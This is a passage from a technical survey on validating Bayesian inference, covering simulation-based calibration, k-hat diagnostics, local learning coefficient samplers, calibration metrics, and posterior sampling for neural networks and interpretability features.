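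The ranks are uniform because the joint density of z and x factors in two ways, p(z) p(x | z) = p(x) p(z | x). The simulation uses the first form, and because the two are equal, the true z given x is distributed exactly like another draw from the posterior. Ten independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to fall in any order, so the true z is equally likely to have any rank among them.

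The shape of the histogram indicates what went wrong. The table shows where the true value falls in the one-variable example with many draws per simulation.

| Error in the computed posterior | Lowest tenth of draws | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape of histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation half the correct size (overconfident) | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
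| Standard deviation twice the correct size (underconfident) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean too low by one standard deviation (biased) | 1% | 12% | 39% | Rising to the right |

A single simulation is not enough to test calibration, because faulty code can look better than correct code on one case. Talts and colleagues consider a model in which the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the true value is 0 and the observation is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Code that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.2, so the true value is less than half a standard deviation from the mean.

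In their experiments, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed the calibration test on a simple linear regression, but a widely used variational method badly underestimated the slope. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave biased draws for a small hierarchical model, but passed after they rewrote the model in different coordinates. Correlation between successive MCMC draws also piles up ranks at the two ends and can look like overconfidence, so the analyst should first thin each chain until its draws are nearly independent.

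If the analyst ranks only the parameters, an algorithm that always returns the prior passes SBC, because the prior is itself calibrated. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that SBC can detect this failure if the analyst also ranks a quantity that depends on both the parameters and the data, and they recommend the likelihood. In the one-variable example, the true z gives x a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the correct posterior.

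Averaging over the whole prior can also hide a local failure. If an encoder's standard deviations are half the correct size for 2% of inputs and correct for the rest, the truth falls in the lowest tenth of the draws 10.3% of the time instead of 10%, a difference too small for 1,000 simulations to detect. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, add that errors in different regions can cancel. They propose drawing each truth from the posterior for the observed data, simulating new data from it, and refitting to the observed and new data together. The truth's rank among the new posterior draws should again be uniform, and the test covers only the region that matters for the analysis. With 50 groups of five observations, this test detected a miscalibration that ordinary SBC missed even with many simulations. It also works for encoders, which have no equivalent of R-hat and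 can process each simulated data set with very little computation.

If SBC finds miscalibration, the simulations may also help correct it. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) extends the procedure to adjust the intervals until they are roughly calibrated.

### The Pareto k-hat diagnostic

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, propose a cheaper check that needs only one variational fit to the data at hand. It draws S values from the approximation q and computes an importance ratio for each:

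r = p(θ, data) / q(θ)

The ratios are all equal if q equals the posterior, but if q is too narrow, a few draws from its tails have very large ratios. The check fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios and gives an estimate, k̂ (k-hat), of its shape parameter k. If k is positive, the ratios have finite moments only up to order 1/k, so a larger k means a heavier tail. The unknown evidence doesn't affect k̂ because it multiplies every ratio by the same constant.

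If q has the same mean as a Gaussian posterior but only a fraction v of its variance, then k = 1 − v. Halving the standard deviation leaves a quarter of the variance, so k = 0.75. For the two correlated weights, the mean-field variance along the worst direction is a tenth of the exact variance, so k = 0.9.

Yao and colleagues regarded a fit as close enough if k̂ was below 0.5, imperfect but useful from 0.5 to 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, now use a single limit that depends on the number of draws:

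k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ S, 0.7)

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. When k is below the limit, the analyst can also smooth the largest ratios and then use the ratios to reweight the draws, which corrects the approximation. The limit reflects how quickly this correction becomes impractical as k increases. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) cites a result that the number of draws needed grows in proportion to exp(k/(1 − k)²). This factor is about 7 for k = 0.5, 2,400 for k = 0.7, and 485 million for k = 0.8.

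A low k̂ does not guarantee an accurate approximation. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) reports a fit with k̂ = 0.40 that was less accurate than another with k̂ = 0.55, and recommends k̂ only for deciding whether reweighting will work. The check can also fail to detect that the approximation misses an entire peak. In the precise version of the unknown-sign model, a Gaussian that covers only the peak at 1.41 never produces a draw near −1.41. All its ratios are practically equal, as they would be if the approximation were accurate.

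A high k̂ does not always mean that the reported uncertainty is too small. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear relationship between k̂ and prediction error in penalised regression, and higher values were associated with prediction intervals that were too wide. The diagnostic judges all the unknowns jointly, so it also becomes harder to pass as their number grows. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) found that no standard variational fit brought k̂ down to 0.7 on any of 50 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 candidate predictors and 500 observations. Between 50% and 68% of fits did so when adapted for reweighting.

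For a feature report, one input's latent value usually matters more than the joint distribution of all latent variables and parameters. Gunawan and colleagues fix the shared parameters at one draw and compute a separate k̂ for each observation's latent variable. This is practical because, with the parameters fixed, the numerator of Bayes' rule can be computed for each latent variable separately. However, the check applies only at that draw and omits uncertainty about the parameters.

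### Sampling around trained weights

Neither check is easy to apply to the weights of a large network. SBC would require many complete fits, and k̂ requires an approximation with a known density, which MCMC draws don't provide. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tests samplers on networks for which one property of the posterior is known. It considers only the region around a single optimal setting of the weights, w₀.

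The property is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the loss at w₀. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, and c and m are constants. With one weight w and loss w², the nearly optimal weights form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter. An ordinary isolated minimum with d weights has λ = d/2. Networks often have lower values because many changes to their weights barely affect the loss.

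Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling near w₀ and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w₀)

Here n is the number of observations, and β = 1/log n flattens the likelihood. A Gaussian prior centred on w₀ keeps the sampler near w₀. If we ignore this prior, the loss w² rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, and multiplying by nβ gives the correct answer of 1/2.

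Interpretability researchers study a particular trained model, so the weights around it are often more relevant to them than distant posterior peaks. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite work in which changes in the LLC during training coincided with qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. Researchers have applied this approach to language models with up to 100 million parameters. Others sample around trained weights to estimate uncertainty in predictions. Both uses depend on the sampler representing the local region correctly.

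The benchmark uses deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear functions between them. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the posterior has complicated flat regions. Recent mathematical results give the exact LLC for these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers that use random batches of data, including SGLD, on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps on each of 100 problems.

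RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight, did best. Every sampler could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but these two did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less variation. They also ranked networks by LLC more reliably. Plain SGLD came close to zero average error only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. The adaptive samplers' advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

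All of these results come from the flattest kind of optimum. At less flat optima, computing the exact LLC was feasible only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. At those optima, both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland couldn't explain. SGLD was accurate there but underestimated the LLC at the flattest optima. Two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, were the best overall in these small networks, but it isn't known whether this holds for larger ones.

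For attention heads in a small language model, where there is no exact LLC to compare against, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent estimates than SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. But consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, and even a correct LLC summarises only the average rise in loss, so a sampler could recover it and still give the wrong spread for a particular feature.

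### Coverage, calibration error and scoring rules

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. Measuring it precisely takes many cases. If the true coverage is 90%, an estimate from 100 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so an estimate of 85% would not be surprising.

Correct coverage at one level can also hide errors elsewhere in the distribution. In an Ebola example in *Generative Modeling*, a method's intervals had close to the stated coverage on 2,000 held-out simulations, but the SBC ranks were not uniform for at least three of the parameters. Modrák and colleagues explain that SBC in effect checks the coverage of intervals of many widths at once.

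For yes-or-no labels, the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst groups predictions with similar stated probabilities into bins and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

where n_b of the N predictions fall in bin b. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers a probability of 80% and another 100 a probability of 60%, and 60 answers in each group are right. The ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. The result depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel.

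A low ECE doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose half of all inputs have some property. One forecaster assigns every input a probability of 50%. Another assigns 90% to half of the inputs and 10% to the rest, and the property occurs at those rates in the two groups. Both have an ECE of 0, but only the second distinguishes inputs that are likely to have the property from those that aren't.

A proper scoring rule distinguishes them. Such a rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If the true probability is p, its expected value is

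p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q = p. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, and lower is better. The log predictive density is also a proper score and works for continuous quantities. In simulations of the one-variable example, where z is known, always reporting the prior gives z an average log density of −1.42, and the exact posterior gives −0.61.

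The direction of a calibration error also matters. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, finds that machine-learning approximations can be overconfident and argues that this is worse than underconfidence when scientists test theories. An interval that is too narrow can lead them to reject the correct value, while an interval that is too wide only fails to rule out wrong values. The same argument applies to a report that a dangerous feature is absent.

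### What an exact posterior guarantees

An exact posterior is calibrated under its own prior and model for the same reason that simulation-based calibration (SBC) ranks are uniform. But its 90% intervals have 90% coverage only on average over the values of z that could have produced x. Coverage can be quite different for inputs with a particular true value of z.

In the one-variable example, 90% intervals contain the true value 93% of the time for inputs with z = 0, but only 63% of the time for inputs with z = 3. The prior pulls the estimates towards 0, which raises coverage at z = 0 and lowers it at z = 3. The average is still 90% because values near 3 are rare under the prior. Coverage is worst on inputs where a feature is unusually strong, which may be the ones an analyst mainly investigates.

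The guarantee also fails if the population changes. If z has variance 4 among the inputs seen in use, instead of the prior's variance of 1, coverage falls to 81% even though the likelihood and the computation are exactly right.

### Model error

SBC can't detect a wrong model, because it simulates its data from that same model. Analysts therefore also use posterior predictive checks. They draw parameters from the posterior, simulate new data from each draw, and see whether the real data look typical. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few diagnostics sensitive to model error. Inaccurate inference could also cause a failure, though, and passing isn't enough to show that the model is right. Säilynoja and colleagues add that the check can be optimistic because it uses the same data for fitting and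 testing.

A model can fit the observations perfectly and still be far too confident about the latent value. Suppose the true coefficient in the one-variable example is 2 but the noise has variance 4, so readings from different inputs have variance 8. An analyst who assumes a noise variance of 1 and estimates the coefficient from many readings will get about √7, or 2.65, because the squared coefficient and the assumed noise variance must add up to 8. The fitted model gives the correct distribution of readings, so no predictive check on single readings can detect the error. Yet the analyst's 90% intervals contain the latent value z only 57% of the time.

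Two readings of each input would expose the mistake, because their true correlation is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.875. Predictive checks therefore need a statistic that depends on the assumption in doubt. Another approach is to run SBC on data simulated from a different process than the fitted model assumes. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) suggests doing this for each candidate model and comparing how far the ranks depart from uniformity. This measures robustness only to errors that the analyst thought to simulate.

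Real observations with known true parameters offer stronger protection against miscalibration. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used such pairs to correct posteriors from a wrong simulator. On a Gaussian test problem with 1,000 pairs, the corrected methods produced nearly uniform ranks on held-out data, while a network trained only on simulations did not.

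### No answer key for latent values

People can supply such pairs when the unknown is a label, but not when it is a latent value. The example with the coefficient √7 shows that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal an error. Researchers have three partial substitutes.

When data are simulated from an assumed model, the true latent values are known. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, train networks to infer which hidden group produced each observation. They can train and test on simulated data because the program that generates each observation also records its group. Comparing the inferred groups with the recorded ones still requires a consistent labelling of the groups.

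Researchers can test calibration on realistic activations by planting features. They add a known amount of a chosen direction to the network's activations and count how often the intervals contain that amount. However, good coverage for planted features may not carry over to learned features, which can be more entangled with one another.

Calibration can be tested with a labelled stand-in, an observable property that should track the latent value. Suppose people can label whether z is positive. In the √7 example, the analyst's model gives a 99.7% probability that z is positive when x = 3, but the true probability is 86%. A few hundred labelled inputs with similar readings would reveal the gap. The same labels would not reveal an error of scale, because doubling every posterior mean and standard deviation leaves the probability that z is positive unchanged. These probabilities could therefore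 be perfectly calibrated even if the reported size of the feature were wrong by a factor of two.

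## Comparing predictive densities from whole neural networks

Researchers usually judge uncertainty methods for whole networks by their predictive densities for held-out labels and measurements, because there are no known latent values to compare against.

To approximate the average over all possible weights, a method supplies S sets of weights and averages the predictions of the resulting networks:

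p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w⁽ˢ⁾)

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct label. The average probability is 0.6, which gives a log score of −0.51, while the three separate log scores average −0.61. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction always scores at least as well as the networks' average log score. Any collection of networks gets this benefit, whether or not it resembles the posterior, so a good score is only indirect evidence of accurate inference.

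### Where the networks come from

The sets of weights are draws from the chains with MCMC and draws from the fitted distribution with a variational approximation. A deep ensemble instead trains several networks from different random starts and gives each network equal weight. The networks often lie near different posterior peaks, but the ensemble includes no spread around any peak, and equal weights needn't match the peaks' posterior probabilities. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) calls deep ensembles a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

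The Laplace approximation trains one network and centres a Gaussian on its weights. The covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w, D) at those weights, so weights that the data determine precisely get small variances. For a network with 11.2 million weights, this matrix has about 63 trillion distinct entries. Practical versions keep only part of it, such as the correlations within each layer.

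A model with two weights, y = w₁w₂x + noise, shows how this can go wrong. Here w₁x is the activation of a single hidden neuron, and both weights have standard Gaussian priors. If the true product is 1 and the data are unlimited, the posterior lies entirely on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and every network on it predicts 1 for x = 1. If training finds w₁ = w₂ = 1, the Laplace approximation has a variance of 0.5 along the tangent to the curve at that point and no variance perpendicular to it. A step of length t along the tangent changes the prediction to 1 − t²/2. The sampled networks therefore predict 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35, although the data determine the prediction exactly.

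The Laplace approximation is known to underfit, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, attributes the underfitting to this kind of mismatch between the Gaussian's shape and the weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged. A common remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. In the example, the slope along the line is zero, so the linearised prediction stays at 1.

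The thesis also proposes a Gaussian over the weights with variance 1 in every direction that leaves the linearised training predictions unchanged, and variance 0 in all others. The resulting predictions are uncertain only for inputs whose predictions change when the weights move in those unchanged directions. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models, though it calls the method's Bayesian assumptions "arguably extreme".

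### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC with gradients over the full data set on 512 of Google's TPU chips to find out what accurate sampling would give. One network was a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and separately on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

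For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240. Each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. Including the discarded draws, the three chains made about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50. They present HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and consider it impractical for most applications.

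HMC had the highest accuracy and log predictive density on all three data sets. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same label. Total variation is the average share of probability that would have to move between labels to turn the method's prediction into HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it indicates how close a very good approximation could come.

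| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | 78.80% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% |
| Mean-field | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% |

The deep ensemble's predictive probabilities were closer to HMC's than the mean-field approximation's were, although only the mean-field method is explicitly an approximation to the posterior. SGLD nearly matched HMC's accuracy, but its probabilities were about as far from HMC's as the ensemble's were. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether two methods give the same uncertainty estimates.

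Many individual HMC draws were overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the true label switched between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one draw to another, but the average over draws was well calibrated. The single ordinary network had the highest calibration error, and the other methods had similar errors.

The evidence that the chains converged is mixed. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but 1.1 is the older limit that Vehtari and colleagues found too loose. R-hat was very large for some individual weights. As in the smaller networks discussed earlier, the chains mixed better in their predictions than in their weights.

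### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

HMC lost its advantage when Izmailov and colleagues altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Its accuracy fell to 70.91%, about six percentage points below the ensemble's, and at high intensities even a single ordinary network did better than HMC.

They suggest that individual HMC draws are worse than networks found by ordinary training, because the posterior includes many settings with a higher training loss, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. To test the idea, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and added noise to the test images. At one noise level, ordinary training gave nearly 60% accuracy and a single HMC draw only about 20%. Sampling from a much sharper posterior, which concentrates on settings with a low training loss, removed this difference. They did not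 repeat the test on the corrupted photographs.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the published CIFAR-10 draws in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* and found that the chains had not converged for corrupted images. All three chains chose the same label on 90% of the clean test images, but for some corruptions they agreed on fewer than 60% of images and their accuracies differed by up to 8%. When Sharma and colleagues resampled draws from a single chain to imitate sampling error, agreement stayed above 94%, so too few draws per chain can't explain the disagreement.

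HMC still seems to do worse than the ensemble on corrupted images, at least for networks that these chains can reach. Averaged over all corruptions, the gap was six percentage points, while the standard deviation between chains was only 0.93 points. But it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the exact posterior and how much is due to regions that all three chains missed.

Detecting that an image is unfamiliar is a separate task from classifying it. Izmailov and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised method that measures how far the network's internal activations for an image lie from those for the training images scored 0.991. On this task, using the activations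 directly worked much better than averaging predictions over hundreds of networks.

### Explanations of the cold posterior effect

Izmailov and colleagues saw no need for a posterior colder than the standard one, at temperature T = 1. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log predictive density than any other temperature they tried, although colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error. Earlier researchers had reported that the standard posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, which, if generally true, would leave little reason to compute it accurately.

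They attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image, such as crops and mirror images. In runs of the original researchers' code on CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. A second version of the network, with a different normalisation method, showed the same pattern. This is plausibly because the likelihood counts each photograph once, although the altered copies carry additional information. If the copies of each photograph carried as much information as k independent photographs, the likelihood should be raised to the power k, and a temperature below 1 does something similar.

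Sommer and Rügamer also cite work that attributes low best temperatures to the choice of likelihood in classification. Carefully checked labels may contain less noise than the standard likelihood allows for, and sharpening compensates. Samplers such as SGLD also lower the best temperature when they spread their draws too widely. For mean-field approximations, the theorem of Odgers and colleagues on overstated predictive variance gives another reason. A low best temperature therefore doesn't show whether the problem lies in the data, the likelihood, the sampler or the variational family.

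### Sampling larger networks

Since 2021, researchers have sampled bigger networks at a far lower cost by starting each chain from a trained network, as Rügamer did in his experiments. Most of the networks in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) still had only two to four hidden layers of 16 neurons, though its larger tests included small image networks. Sommer and Rügamer have collected newer results for networks with millions of sampled weights:

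| Network and sampled weights | Data or task | Measure | Rival method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30, deep ensemble | −0.26 |
| ResNet-18, 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.90, deep ensemble | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million | Imagenette | Log predictive density | −0.99, deep ensemble | −0.77 |
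| Vision transformer, 22 million | Imagenette | Accuracy | 0.77, deep ensemble | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Negative log density (lower is better) | 0.56, weight averaging | 0.31 |
| Wide convolutional network, 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.014, weight averaging | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | AUROC | 0.80, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.95 |
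| Llama 3, 218 million of 8 billion | English text | Loss (lower is better) | 4.20, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.40 |

The clearest comparison uses a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as language models. Sampling and the ensemble were equally accurate, but sampling's mean log probability for the correct label was 0.22 higher, which means about 25% more probability in the geometric mean. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) ran this experiment with four parallel chains on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Its sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient and random noise change only the direction. Two older batch-based samplers did worse with the same tuning budget, so tuning alone does not explain the result.

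The ResNet-18 result is less convincing. In one table in the original paper, the same sampler has an accuracy of 0.886 and a log predictive density of −0.355 on CIFAR-10, with a network of the same size. If those figures were comparable with the ensemble's, sampling would have done worse on both measures.

This table does not compare sampling with ensembles for the 73-million-weight network or Llama 3. For the 73-million-weight network, it compares sampling with weight averaging, which produces one network by averaging the weights along a training run. Some of sampling's advantage in these rows may therefore come from averaging predictions, which an ensemble would also do. For Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, sampling greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar text but raised the loss on English text by 0.2, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct text fell by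 about 18%.

### A comparison that favours mean-field

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reached a different conclusion about small networks. They fitted networks of varying width, depth and activation function to 500 noisy points from the curve x² sin(10x), using NUTS and mean-field approximations. NUTS predicted the curve more accurately at every width from 20 to 2,000 neurons. However, its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the curve less often than the mean-field intervals did.

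With 1,000 or more sigmoid neurons, which map their input to the range from 0 to 1, the mean-field approximation returned to the prior regardless of the data, as a theorem predicts for wide networks with sigmoid-like activations. ReLU networks avoided this problem. Adding layers generally improved the mean-field fits but not the NUTS fits, and going from one hidden layer to six made NUTS more than 15 times slower with ReLU and more than 30 times slower with sigmoid. For points outside the range of the training data, wide ReLU networks under NUTS had the lowest errors, but their intervals contained almost none of the true values.

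Sheinkman and Wade suspect poor mixing, but combining several NUTS runs didn't improve the uncertainty estimates in their example, so missed peaks may not be the whole explanation. Even intervals from an exact posterior have their stated coverage only on average over curves drawn from the prior, and they tested a single curve. The wider mean-field intervals also aren't necessarily closer to the posterior's, because mean-field can overstate the variance near the training data.

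Their results are therefore good evidence about which method gave useful intervals for this curve, but weak evidence about which one approximated the posterior better. A faster alternative to NUTS is to combine ten mean-field fits from different starts. Equal averaging or stacking of these fits improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, and one NUTS run with 20 neurons took as long as 35 mean-field fits.

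### The dispute over cost and convergence

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is ready to replace approximations based on optimisation. They say that sampling from a well-trained starting point takes about as long as the initial training. In their example, a regression using a network with three layers of 16 neurons, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match one chain of 1,000 draws, and it took longer to train.

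The estimate applies to each chain separately. Four chains take about as much compute as training eight networks, because each chain needs a training run and a sampling run of similar length. That is twice the compute of an ensemble of four networks, but negligible compared with the 61 million passes of the HMC reference.

Prediction is a bigger computational burden. Each stored draw is a complete network that needs its own pass for every new input. Ten chains with 1,000 draws each require 10,000 passes per input, or 1,000 in succession on each of ten processor cores. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that even with such parallelisation, prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network, and they consider this the main practical obstacle. Storing 1,000 draws of the 22-million-weight transformer at four bytes per weight would also take 88 gigabytes.

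Researchers usually keep only every tenth or hundredth draw to save resources, but this can discard rare possibilities. If 1% of the posterior's networks gave an input a dangerous classification, 100 independent draws would include none of them 37% of the time. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing nearly all the draws and then compressing them into a smaller set suited to the task. They note that estimating the probability of rare outcomes requires more draws than estimating an average prediction, and may require different ones.

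Critics object that nobody can prove the chains have converged. Sommer and Rügamer concede this for large networks under any realistic budget, and describe sampling as an approximate method too. They defend it because it predicts better in many cases than methods with more rigid assumptions. This is a reasonable argument for using sampling to make predictions, but it gives up MCMC's guarantee of eventual accuracy. Chains that start from trained networks mostly stay near those networks, so in practice the method is close to a deep ensemble with local spread around each member.

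Critics doubt that anyone could store many copies of the largest language models' weights. Sommer and Rügamer reply that organisations able to train such models could also afford the storage, but this doesn't address the computation needed to run many copies for every query. More practically, they suggest sampling only part of the model, such as low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a frozen network.

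They also acknowledge that the benefit of sampling is unclear for open-ended text. Many continuations of a sentence are acceptable, so a model's outputs can vary widely even when its weights are known with certainty. The case for sampling is stronger when a language model is used as a classifier, for example to sort medical cases, because the predictive density then covers a fixed set of answers that people can later check.

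### The density of an observation in a latent-variable model

In a model with latent inputs, the predictive density is hard to compute even for a single network with fixed weights, because it is the evidence p(x), an integral over the latent variables z. Averaging the likelihood over draws of z from the prior gives an unbiased estimate, but few of those draws give x a high likelihood. In the one-variable example with x = 3, the relative error of the average is about 1.65/√S for S draws. If an observation had ten independent latent variables, each with its own reading of 3, a relative error of 10% would require roughly 50 million draws.

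Li and Liu (2026), in *BayesNDE*, use the latent posterior to find the values of z that matter. Their method first trains a decoder and fixes its weights. For each new observation, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Run HMC on the latent posterior, which requires only the product π(z) = p(x | z) p(z).
2. Fit a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions to some of the draws, and mix in a small share of the prior to cover regions the chain may have missed. Call the result q.
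3. Draw new values from q and combine them with the remaining HMC draws by bridge sampling.

Bridge sampling rests on an identity that holds for any positive function h for which both averages are finite:

p(x) = E_q[h(z) π(z)] / E_posterior[h(z) q(z)]

The posterior is π(z)/p(x), so the denominator equals the numerator divided by p(x), and their ratio is p(x). The best choice of h depends on p(x), so the method starts with a rough estimate of p(x) and updates it until it converges. The error is smaller when q is closer to the posterior.

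On five real data sets, the method gave the highest average log density of the seven models Li and Liu compared. Its gains over the next-best model ranged from 3.7 on recordings of brain activity to 19.0 on pen strokes. On a simulated distribution with 20 dimensions, the rank correlation between estimated and true densities was 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the next-best model. In a 15-dimensional test, removing bridge sampling reduced this correlation only from 0.63 to 0.59, so much of the advantage probably comes from the trained decoder. The voice data set is also an easier test than it looks, because recordings from the same 42 patients appear in both the training and test data.

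Li and Liu prove that the estimate converges to the fitted model's density, not the true density of the data. The method also omits uncertainty about the decoder's weights and is slower than several of its rivals. Still, it shows that sampling a latent posterior can be worthwhile even for someone with no interest in the latent values.

### Good predictions and uncertain activations

A predictive density can reveal little about a hidden activation. In the model y = w₁w₂x + noise, with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Every network on this curve predicts 1 for x = 1, but the hidden neuron's activation is w₁, which varies along the curve. If we consider only positive weights, the exact posterior gives this activation a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.48.

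| Method | Prediction for x = 1, mean ± standard deviation | Standard deviation of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, positive weights | 1 ± 0 | 0.48 |
| Laplace, without linearisation | 0.75 ± 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fix w₂ at 1 and infer only w₁ | 1 ± 0 | 0 |

Fixing one weight gives perfect predictions but a completely wrong estimate of the activation's uncertainty. The Laplace approximation gets the activation's spread nearly right, although its predictions are the worst of the three. Someone who chose between these two methods by their predictive densities would therefore pick the wrong one for reporting the activation's uncertainty.

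Something similar can happen in large networks. Sharma and colleagues trained image classifiers that had distributions over some weights and fixed values for the rest. On CIFAR-10, a mean-field network with distributions over all its weights had a negative log density of 0.214, compared with 0.187 for an ordinary network. Restricting the distributions to the output layer and the last block of layers improved the score to 0.168. With a Laplace approximation, uncertainty in just the input and output layers slightly outperformed uncertainty in all layers and involved about 900 times fewer uncertain weights. These networks predicted well even though they represented no uncertainty about most of the weights that produce their internal features.

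Better predictive densities are more informative about features when the quantity of interest concerns the network's output. In the two-weight model, removing the hidden neuron by setting its activation to 0 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0 in every network on the curve, so the effect is certain. Adding 0.5 to the activation changes the prediction by 0.5w₂, which varies across networks. In a wider network, even the effect of removal can be uncertain because several neurons may share one role.

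The posterior describes the other networks that the same data would support, so this spread does not apply to a single trained network with known weights. The posterior matters most when a researcher wants a finding about a feature to hold after retraining.

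## Uncertainty about sparse autoencoder features

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations of the same language model can learn substantially different features. A report that a feature is present on some input can be wrong in two ways. The encoder may mark the feature as active when it isn't, or the feature may be an accident of one training run, with no counterpart in any other SAE.

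### The model that an SAE implies

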